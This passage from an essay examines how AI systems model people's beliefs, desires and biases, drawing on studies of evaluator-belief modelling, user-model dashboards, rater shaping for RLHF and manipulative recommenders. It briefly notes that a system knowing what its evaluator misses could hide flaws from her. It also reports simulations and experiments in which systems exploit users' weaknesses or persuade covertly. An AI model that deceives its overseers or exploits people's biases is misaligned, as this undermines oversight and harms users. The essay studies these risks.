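The network could learn to estimate beliefs and desires only because the simulator supplied the right answers during training. No such answers are available for real people, so Doering and colleagues suggest substitutes based on behavior. Past destinations could show what people want, and a commuter who changes route only after a disruption is announced has probably just learned about it.

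The simulation also fixes the answer to a question that Armstrong and Mindermann show is open for real people. The pedestrians' tastes never change, so if one stops visiting the noodle bar, a changed belief is a likely explanation. A real customer might have grown tired of noodles, moved house or fallen out with the owner. A network trained on the simulator would have no way to represent these explanations, so its belief variable would probably change instead, and the screen would show that the customer thinks the noodle bar is closed.

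The researchers openly assume that behaviour comes from beliefs and desires, and say that the quantities they try to estimate are not well defined otherwise. Their model uses "intention" only for the chosen destination, and includes nothing like the reluctance to reconsider that Bratman considered essential. The experiment is good evidence that a network can hold editable estimates of desire when the world contains desires of the assumed form, but it does not show whether such estimates would mean anything for people.

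### What the evaluator thought she saw

A supervisor's false beliefs also matter. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and approved when it grasped a ball. Sometimes they mistakenly approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that a learner should treat such feedback as a response to what the evaluator believed had happened. The approval then counts as evidence that she likes grasping rather than hands held in front of balls.

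They describe behaviour by its features, such as "the code works" or "the code has a security flaw". Each feature is worth something to the evaluator, and the learner has to find out how much:

true value = Σ (amount of the feature present) × (its worth)

feedback = Σ (amount the evaluator believes is present) × (its worth)

The learner knows the feedback and has a *human belief model*, which specifies the features each piece of behaviour really has and the features the evaluator believes it has.

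A simplified version of one of their examples involves three programs. Working code is worth 2 to the evaluator and a security flaw is worth −5, but the learner doesn't know these values.

| Program | What it contains | What the evaluator believes | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | working code | working code | 2 |
| B | working code and a hidden flaw | working code | 2 |
| C | working code and an obvious flaw | working code and a flaw | −3 |

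A learner that sees only A and B and assumes the evaluator notices everything will conclude that flaws don't matter to her, since B has one and got the same score as A. If it then sees C, no single value for a flaw fits all three scores, and the best compromise is −2.5, half the true value.

A learner with accurate information about what she believed avoids this mistake. From A and B, it infers that working code is worth 2, but it gets no evidence about flaws. From program C, it learns that a flaw is worth −5, so it can calculate that B is worth −3 to her, although she gave it a 2.

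Without program C, however, every possible worth of a flaw fits the scores equally well. A learner could even conclude that the evaluator likes security flaws. Lang and Forré call what remains undetermined the ambiguity, and prove that

ambiguity = Λ(ker(E) ∩ V)

Here V is the set of possible worths the learner considers. E turns worths into feedback, and its kernel, ker(E), contains every change in worths that leaves all feedback unchanged. Λ turns those changes into differences in the true value of behaviour. If those differences are all zero, the learner can recover the evaluator's values for everything the AI system might do.

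This is guaranteed if the features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features she believed she saw in the examples. She doesn't have to catch every flaw, but she must notice each kind of flaw at least sometimes. Prior knowledge of what she wants can also fill a gap. In another example, a learner works out how much a child values four features of stories from the child's opinion of only three stories, because it already knows that the child's liking for scary stories is the exact opposite of their liking for moral lessons.

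This is a strong argument for representing beliefs, because the learner that ignored them drew a false conclusion from honest feedback. But it is idealised, since it assumes that the evaluator's scores are consistent with her beliefs and that the learner knows exactly what she noticed. A learner that wrongly assumes she saw the flaw in program B makes the same mistake as the one that ignored her beliefs. A system that knows what its evaluator tends to miss could also use that knowledge to hide flaws from her.

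### When the belief model is only roughly right

Nobody has a complete list of the features an evaluator cares about, so Lang and Forré look for a weaker condition under which a learner can use a model that differs from the true one. They say that the learner's model *covers* the true model if, for every way the evaluator might value things under the true model, some setting of the learner's model gives exactly the same feedback and true values.

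Suppose the evaluator treats all security flaws as one category, while the learner distinguishes password leaks from memory errors. The learner's model covers hers, because it can give both kinds of flaw a worth of −5. But if the flaw in program C is a password leak, the learner finds out only what leaks are worth. It still needs an example in which she notices a memory error, or an assumption that she dislikes both equally. In general, a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. If it leaves none, however, any worths that reproduce the evaluator's feedback also give the right values.

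Covering alone is easy. A model with the single feature "goodness" can represent any evaluator, provided it specifies how much goodness each behaviour has and how much the evaluator believes it has. But a designer would already need to know the evaluator's values to specify this.

Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from a language model's internal activity. A capable model would process everything the AI system did. A second model would process only what the evaluator saw and imitate her limited understanding. The second could be the same model instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version. The learner would find the worths that make the second model match her feedback, then apply them to the first. They present the idea as preliminary, don't test it, and consider the imitation of the evaluator its most speculative part.

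The theorem in this proposal requires only that some translation of the features into the evaluator's concepts exists. The designer doesn't need to know the translation, and nobody has to be able to read the features. Modelling a supervisor's beliefs could therefore make her feedback more useful without making the system easier for her to understand.

### The chatbot's picture of its user

Language models already form estimates of the people they talk to, and researchers have tried to show these estimates to users. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict some property from a network's internal activity, to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The dashboard showed these estimates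 beside the conversation and let the user change them. When the user changed one, the system added a fixed pattern to the chatbot's internal activity to push it towards the value the user had chosen.

The researchers found that reading and changing worked best with different probes. The reading probes used the chatbot's activity at the end of an added unfinished sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", while the control probes used its activity at the end of the user's own message. The reading probes were slightly more accurate, but the control probes changed the chatbot's answers more reliably. With the control probes, another language model could tell which setting had produced which answer for 93% to 100% of the questions, compared with 80% to 93% with the reading probes.

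*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) finds a similar gap for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction in the network that best detected the concept was not the one that best changed it. Designers therefore can't assume that a good way to read a concept in a system is also a good way to control it.

Nineteen people tried the dashboard while asking for advice about an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns of conversation, its estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. One man discovered why the chatbot kept suggesting dresses when the dashboard showed that it had classified him as a woman. The dashboard accurately showed the chatbot's mistake, which he needed to know about to correct it.

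Editing also revealed unexpected behaviour. The chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. One woman got better answers when she told the system that she was a man. In her case, the problem was how the chatbot used its estimate of her gender, not the estimate itself. A dashboard that shows only the estimate gives users no way to change how the chatbot uses it.

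These four attributes are facts about people, not mental states. The study is good evidence that users want to see and change what a system assumes about them, at least among its mostly young and highly educated participants. It does not test whether beliefs and desires would be the most useful things to show.

### A model of users or of their words?

In a talk, Viegas (2024), one of the dashboard's designers, questioned what the probes detect. If someone writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe predicts that the user is wealthy. It may be detecting that the chatbot represents the user as wealthy, or only that the message contains words associated with wealth.

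Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this by training a classifier only on short sequences of text from the conversations. It was right 92% to 98% of the time. The published reading probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, which is within the classifier's margin of error. The text alone revealed the users' attributes because Chen and colleagues had asked language models to role-play users and make sure that each conversation reflected the attribute. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy neither establishes nor rules out that the chatbot represents its users. The editing experiments are better evidence that something inside the chatbot depends on these attributes, although pushing a network's activations in some direction doesn't prove that the network normally uses that direction.

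A newer method avoids staged conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model real conversations and asked it multiple-choice questions about each user. They compressed its internal activity into 128 numbers and added these to a second copy of the model, which was given only the questions. They trained the compression until the second copy gave much the same answers as the first. Since the second copy had no other information about the user, the 128 numbers had to contain the first copy's information about that person.

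The method covers 13 attributes. Some are demographic, but others are closer to folk psychology, such as the user's emotional state, trust in AI, and whether the user wants the truth or confirmation. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, editing the 128 numbers changed the answer about the chosen attribute 78% of the time, compared with 21% for edits of the same size to the model's ordinary internal activity. Edits also changed the model's behavior, including how often it refused requests.

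However, editing one attribute also changed the answers about the others 37% of the time on average. A supervisor who corrects the system's view of a user's income may therefore change its view of the user's education or mood without meaning to. Some of this could be reasonable, because income and education are correlated, but a user who corrects the system about their income has not told it anything about their mood.

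Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on explicit statements about the user did almost perfectly on similar statements (0.99) but badly on natural conversations (0.43). Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both. Testing a readable user model on examples in which users say outright what they are like may therefore overstate how well it works in natural conversations.

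### Does the variable mean what its label says?

Four of the 13 attributes were nearly the same inside the models. Holmov and colleagues compared the edits that make a user seem well-intentioned, trusting of AI, tolerant of its errors and conversational in style. All four pushed the models in almost the same direction, with an average similarity of 0.91 on a scale where 1 means identical. If a dashboard showed these attributes on four separate dials, the dials would all reflect one impression of the user, but a supervisor might mistake their agreement for four pieces of evidence. The dials would also make it hard to represent someone who distrusts AI but means no harm.

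A similar problem could affect a variable labelled "thinks the café is open". A customer who disliked the café would be less likely to go there, just like one who believed it was closed. If the variable partly or wholly tracks whether the customer likes the café, lowering it will still change the network's prediction in the expected direction, so a successful edit doesn't show that the label is right. An announcement that the café had reopened would be a better test, because it would change the belief but not the dislike. But people have to supply the assumptions behind that test, as they do for everything Armstrong calls structured white-box knowledge.

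Another approach is to judge a description of a network by what it predicts. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, train an assistant to predict a language model's behaviour from the model's internal activity. A description that predicts well must be at least partly true of the model. But it may refer to demographic clues or common phrases, so a supervisor who wants to know what beliefs the system attributes to a customer would still have to check that the description is about belief.

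### A readable summary beside an unreadable model

A display of a model's estimated beliefs and desires can mislead a supervisor, as the pedestrian experiment shows. The matched model estimates both but doesn't use the estimates to predict the destination, so a supervisor could correct every one of them and the prediction would stay the same. On a screen, it would still look as transparent as the bottleneck model, which estimates the same things and had almost identical F1 scores for false beliefs.

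The bottleneck removes this problem for what the network has learned from earlier trips, but not for the current path. The encoding of the path is a list of 64 unlabelled numbers that goes straight to the final prediction. It could contain clues about what the pedestrian wants that would not appear on the screen. A stricter design would force the path through labelled variables too, but it would probably predict less well, because it would lose any relevant information the designers had not thought to label.

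Large language models have far more of these unlabelled routes. According to Holmov and colleagues, research from the organisation Transluce found that the most capable models change their behaviour according to who they think the user is, but rarely mention it. The 128 numbers that Holmov and colleagues use contain a model's answers to questions about the user, and they acknowledge that these answers may not be its whole picture of the user. If nobody asks the model whether the customer thinks the café is open, its estimate may influence what it says without appearing in the 128 numbers.

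### Can values be kept in a separate part?

Steiner argues in *The AI is the model* that the idea of a separate part for human values is mistaken. He had once hoped to extract something like a utility function and plug it into a planning system. He now thinks, as his strawberry example suggests, that a want makes sense only within a whole way of seeing the world. He compares this with the world of a bloodsucking tick, which consists mainly of things to climb and warm-blooded animals that it recognises by smell and temperature. To describe what a tick wants, one would have to describe that world.

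A system with a complete understanding of people might be able to convert all this into a score for every possible history of the world. But Steiner thinks the list of scores would be far too large to build or use. The planner would have to keep consulting the model of people instead, and if training adjusted both at once, they would develop "like two trees growing intertwined". What people say about ethics could also change how the system interprets evidence about their values, or even how it makes decisions. He concludes that the whole system contains the values, rather than any separate part of it.

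The systems that keep desires separate support his view in one respect. The pedestrian network can list desires only because its designers fixed the 24 places in advance. If a new noodle bar opened, the network would have no variable for wanting to go there, and Doering and colleagues say that an open-ended set of places would need a different design. Lang and Forré's practical proposal keeps the worth of each feature in a separate list, but the list has no meaning without the language model whose internal features it refers to.

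A supervisor rarely needs a complete account of someone's values, though. She may only want to know whether the assistant thinks this customer has heard that the café is closed. A system can have a variable for that even if the rest of its understanding is intertwined. But Steiner's argument limits what she can conclude from the variable, because it depends on what the system takes "closed" to mean. If the system counts a café as open whenever someone is inside, a correct estimate of the customer's belief will look like a mistake when the cleaner arrives. To find such an error, she would have to compare the variable with what happens in a range of cases, including some the designers didn't expect.

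## Can a model of people change the people it describes?

A supervisor can check an assistant's estimate of what a customer wants by watching what the customer does next. But if the assistant has already acted on the estimate, the customer may have changed to fit it. People also have this effect on one another. In *The Complementarity of Mindshaping and Mindreading*, Peters describes Will, a cabinetmaker who wrongly believes that his teenage son Ron wants to be one too. Will gives Ron woodworking tools for his birthdays, shows him how to use them and praises his efforts. Ron enjoys the attention, practises to keep it, and gradually comes to want to be a cabinetmaker.

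An assistant could do the same to Ron. Suppose it inferred from a single video about dovetail joints that he loved woodworking, and recommended more woodworking videos every evening. If he eventually took up the hobby, it would look from the assistant's records as if the first inference had been right.

### Learning to be predictable

McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, argues that people use folk psychology mainly to form and regulate their own and one another's minds according to shared norms. She contrasts this *regulative view* with what she calls the standard view, on which people use folk psychology to detect mental states that people already have, in order to explain and predict what they do. Tadeusz Zawidzki (2026), in *What Is Mindshaping?*, defends a view similar to McGeer's and uses it to explain why people are so much better than other primates at cooperating with strangers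 on large projects.

McGeer compares folk psychology with chess. A beginner learns the rules and strategies through practice and a lot of correction. As she learns to play properly, she also learns to see what other players are trying to do. If her opponent moves a rook diagonally, she tells him he can't do that, rather than trying to work out which unusual rules he is following.

Folk psychology has norms for what to believe given the evidence, what to want, and what to do given those beliefs and desires. A girl who says she wants to go to the park and then refuses to put on her shoes will hear, "I thought you wanted to go." She has to go, change her mind or explain herself. After years of this, she mostly does what she says she wants, and other people can predict her. Dennett defended the intentional stance by pointing to how well it predicts behavior, and McGeer offers this training as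 a reason for its success.

Nobody trains squirrels in this way, yet we can predict that a squirrel that fears a dog will run up a tree. McGeer answers that any animal has to act more or less rationally to survive. People start with the same tendency but can also state the norms, argue about them and try to change themselves. If so, regulation accounts for only part of folk psychology's success.

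McGeer's view also suggests how a value learner should treat what people say about themselves. She defines values as desires that we think we ought to have and try to live by, even when other desires are stronger. When a smoker says "I want to quit", she is making up her mind and taking responsibility for the result, more than reporting a desire she has detected in herself. A system that treats her statement as a commitment has a reason to help her keep it, even though the statement may deserve little weight in a forecast of her next cigarette.

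### What evidence would tell the two views apart?

Defenders of both views accept that people read minds and also shape them, but disagree about which comes first. Peters writes that McGeer and Zawidzki hold that mindreading works as well as it does only because of mindshaping.

They argue that shared norms narrow down the many possible explanations of what a person does. They also point out that when someone contradicts herself, we usually criticise her instead of revising our theory of what she believes. But we can only do that if we have some idea of what she believed before. Peters concludes that shaping and reading minds depend on each other. *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?* lists the conditions that mindshaping must meet to play the role Zawidzki gives it. One of them is independence from mindreading, which looks like the hardest to satisfy.

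McGeer thinks her view also better predicts where understanding fails. We find people from very different cultures harder to understand, and non-autistic people have as much trouble understanding autistic people as autistic people have understanding them. She argues that the standard view can't easily explain this symmetry. But some of its defenders think we predict others by imagining ourselves in their place, which would also work badly in both directions between people with different minds.

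Experiments on coordination support a mixed view. *Mindshaping, coordination, and intuitive alignment*, by Perez-Zapata, Apperly and colleagues, discusses games in which two people have to coordinate their choices without communicating. Different groups make different choices, as one would expect if upbringing had shaped how people choose. But people can also adapt to coordinate with members of another group, so they can predict people shaped by other norms.

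There is direct evidence that attributing a mental state to someone can help produce it. Peters cites a large review that found such self-fulfilling prophecies are real and occasionally powerful, but often moderate, fragile and temporary. This shows that attributing mental states can shape people, but not that shaping comes first.

A better test would vary how much people hold one another to account. Pairs of strangers could play a long series of games, announcing each time what they intend to do. In half the pairs, players could demand an explanation whenever their partner did something else. New observers would then watch the same number of moves from each group and predict the rest. The regulative view implies that players who had to explain themselves would be easier to predict, even though the observers knew no more about them. *Mindshaping and strategic learning* (2025) treats mutual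 influence mathematically, as a basis for designing laboratory experiments on mindshaping.

If the regulative view is even partly right, a belief–desire model will fit best where people hold one another to its norms. It will fit other people less well, and an assistant that relies on it may push them to conform. McGeer notes that the norms go well beyond rationality and include harmful ones, such as some norms about gender. An assistant that assumed every new mother wanted to stay at home, and planned her week accordingly, would enforce such a norm as well as make a prediction.

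Replacing folk psychology would not avoid the problem. Churchland hoped that people would learn to understand themselves through neuroscience, and on the regulative view, learning this would change them. *How scientific psychology shapes minds* recalls Freud's boast that nobody had recognised repression before him. People who have learned the concept can now ask themselves what they are repressing. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people who talk to language models may come to believe that their own minds work the same way, such as by thinking that human speech is only the prediction of the next word. This hypothesis has no experimental support yet. But someone who saw her promises as likely sequences of words might feel less bound by them, and a model that treated them that way would then predict her behaviour better than before.

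### Teaching people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to make people fit a model of human preferences, whereas designers usually try to make the model fit people. Participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses 1 point for each move and gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination, then compared pairs of short clips of the vehicle driving. A learning algorithm had to infer the point values from their choices alone.

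To do so, it has to assume something about how people compare clips. On the *partial return* account, they prefer the clip with more points in it. On the *regret* account, they prefer the clip whose decisions fall less far short of the best possible ones. In a game without chance,

regret = best total from the start − (points in the clip + best total from where it ends)

Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from its destination, so the best it can do is 50 − 10 = 40. In clip A, it makes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the destination.

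| Clip | Points in the clip | Best total from where it ends | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 37 | 5 |
| B | −3 | 43 | 0 |

With β = 1, someone who compares points will choose A about 73% of the time, while someone who compares regret will choose it less than 1% of the time. A learner that assumes the wrong comparison for either person will misinterpret that person's choices.

The researchers tried three ways to bring people closer to a chosen account. They showed some participants each clip's points or regret. This isn't practical outside an experiment, because the designer would already need to know the reward function. They trained others to calculate either points or regret, and tested some of them on a different game about a spaceship. For a third set of participants, they changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some saw "Which path has better immediate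 outcomes?" and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

They also tried changing the question in a game with random tunnels, where a good decision can turn out badly. For this game they added a third account, *change in expected return*, which scores a clip by how much better or worse off the vehicle ends up, including by luck. The question for this account was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

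The table compares each group with a control group. A learned reward counts as better if it more often led to near-optimal play, meaning a score more than 90% of the way from the random-play score to the best possible score.

| Intervention | Intended account | Participants (intervention / control) | Did choices fit the account better? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figure | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Better |
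| Showing the figure | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Better |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Better |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | No clear effect | Better |
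| Changing the question, with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | No clear effect | Better |
| Changing the question, with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | No clear effect | Mixed |

People can clearly be influenced in this way, but the direction of the influence is hard to control. In the game with chance, the question meant to encourage the change-in-expected-return account significantly shifted choices towards regret instead. People trained to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating on the new game than those who had learned to add up points, so the training may have tired them out. Most of the groups were very small, and the researchers judged the learned rewards by comparing graphs, without significance tests.

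### Clearer answers or worse evidence?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. They can separate the two because they gave participants the reward function. Similarly, a doctor might explain that 10 on a pain scale means the worst pain imaginable. The explanation doesn't change the patient's pain, but it helps the doctor understand the patient's answer.

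A designer doesn't know a real user's reward function in advance. Suppose a patient wants an operation, and an assistant asks her whether having it or leaving things alone has better immediate outcomes. She may truthfully answer that leaving things alone does, because the operation will hurt and the benefits will take months. A learner can correctly record this as a judgement about the next few weeks, but if it records the answer as her preference, it will steer her away from the operation. And if weeks of such questions led her to stop thinking about next year, the designer would have changed what she wants while trying to measure it.

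Even when people's wants are fixed, getting people to conform better to the model doesn't guarantee a better result. The people trained to compare points did so, but the learner's reward function got worse. The researchers attribute this to the partial return account, which can leave the rewards underdetermined. For example, if two clips have the same number of moves, adding 2 points to every move raises both totals equally, so comparing the clips can't show whether a move loses or gains a point. A vehicle that gained a point for every move would score highest by driving around forever.

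Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking people in several ways and combining the answers. For example, comparing outcomes shows that winning the lottery is better than losing, and comparing decisions shows that buying a ticket is a mistake. A designer could also show people what the system does after learning from their answers and ask whether they meant that. A patient who sees that the assistant has cancelled her operation, for example, will probably notice the problem.

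Some of a system's influence on people's answers may be welcome. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which raters changed their judgements because they knew that a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own opinions to teach it better norms. A rater who marks down a cruel joke she enjoys gives poor evidence of what makes her laugh, but she does express one of her values in McGeer's sense.

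### Knowing people's weaknesses

A system that learns people's biases can use this knowledge against them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that a system with its own goals is most dangerous if it knows people's biases but not their values. Such a system can get people's cooperation only by exploiting their biases, whereas one that knows only what people want has to offer them something they want in exchange.

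Gorman and Armstrong illustrate this with a simulated recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and earns a point if the user watches to the end. Five features of a video relate to the user's preferences, such as genre and storyline. Five relate to the user's weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. Let *a* be the squared distance between the video and the user's preferences, and *b* the squared distance between the video and the user's weaknesses:

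P(watching to the end) = exp(−a − b)

benefit to the user = 10 − 100a

A benefit of zero means watching is as good for the user as whatever else they would have done. Suppose one video suits the user's tastes but has no tricks (a = 0.02, b = 0.80), and another suits them less well but is full of cliffhangers (a = 0.15, b = 0.05). The user would gain 8 points from the first and lose 5 from the second, but the recommender picks the second because the user would finish it with probability 0.82, compared with 0.44 for the first.

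Across 150 simulated users, a recommender with information about both their preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of videos on average but left them worse off, with an average benefit of about −2.4. A recommender that always chose the video the user would like best got them to finish only 46%, with an average benefit of about 3. Two other recommenders started with partial information, one about preferences and the other about weaknesses. They were equally good at getting users to watch, but the one that started with only weaknesses did more harm at first. As each learned the information it lacked, the average benefit to users approached −2.4 in both cases.

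The two fully informed recommenders had the same information about their users, but their different goals led one to harm users and the other to help them. So the result supports Gorman and Armstrong's ranking only for systems that don't already aim at what people want.

They advise having systems learn values directly, instead of learning biases first and then deducing values from behaviour. But any direct method has to interpret what people say, and Miriam's two answers about the vaccine show that doing so requires some knowledge of how people make mistakes.

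### How much can an AI system influence people?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems shifted people's views on policy by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did. In another experiment, where people could donate part of a £1 bonus, talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. But among people surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9.

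Hidden influence on everyday users may be much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that covertly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had shifted views by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

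Persuasion can also work when it offers people nothing in return. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between two virtual funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund cut it by almost 30.

None of these experiments compares systems that use different kinds of models of people, so they show only how large the influence can be. Hackenburg and colleagues trace most of the AI systems' advantage to the number of factual claims the systems made, accurate or not. When the researchers limited a system to human speed and message length, it did no better than coached debaters. A system may therefore be able to persuade people without a detailed model of their weaknesses.

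### Does separating values from biases make exploitation easier?

A recommender that already predicts its users well would gain little power from separate variables for values and biases. The fully informed recommender in the simulation chose videos only by the probability that the user would finish them. A purely predictive model with the same accuracy would have chosen the same videos and done the same harm, even without a variable for weaknesses.

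The separation could increase the risk when a system meets new people or new situations. A system with a predictive model needs relevant data to learn that a trick works. A system with an explicit model that lists "gives in to pleasures once they are near" can work out a trick nobody has tried, such as making an offer just as someone is about to go to bed. A company that obtained such a model could also use the list directly, even if the designers had built the model to help people resist temptation.

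On the other hand, a system can't aim at what people want unless it estimates that separately from what they will do. Separate variables for belief, desire and intention would also let an auditor check whether recommendations match users' preferences or their weaknesses, which the auditor couldn't tell from a forecast that a user will finish 82% of videos of a given kind.

Keeping the estimates of people's biases away from the part of the system that decides what to show them would not be enough if the system were still rewarded when people watch. The simulated recommender that started with only users' preferences still learned their weaknesses from which videos they finished. The designer would have to change what the system is rewarded for, and the auditor would need estimates of users' preferences that the recommendations had not already influenced. For Ron, that means finding out what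 he wanted before he saw the first woodworking video.
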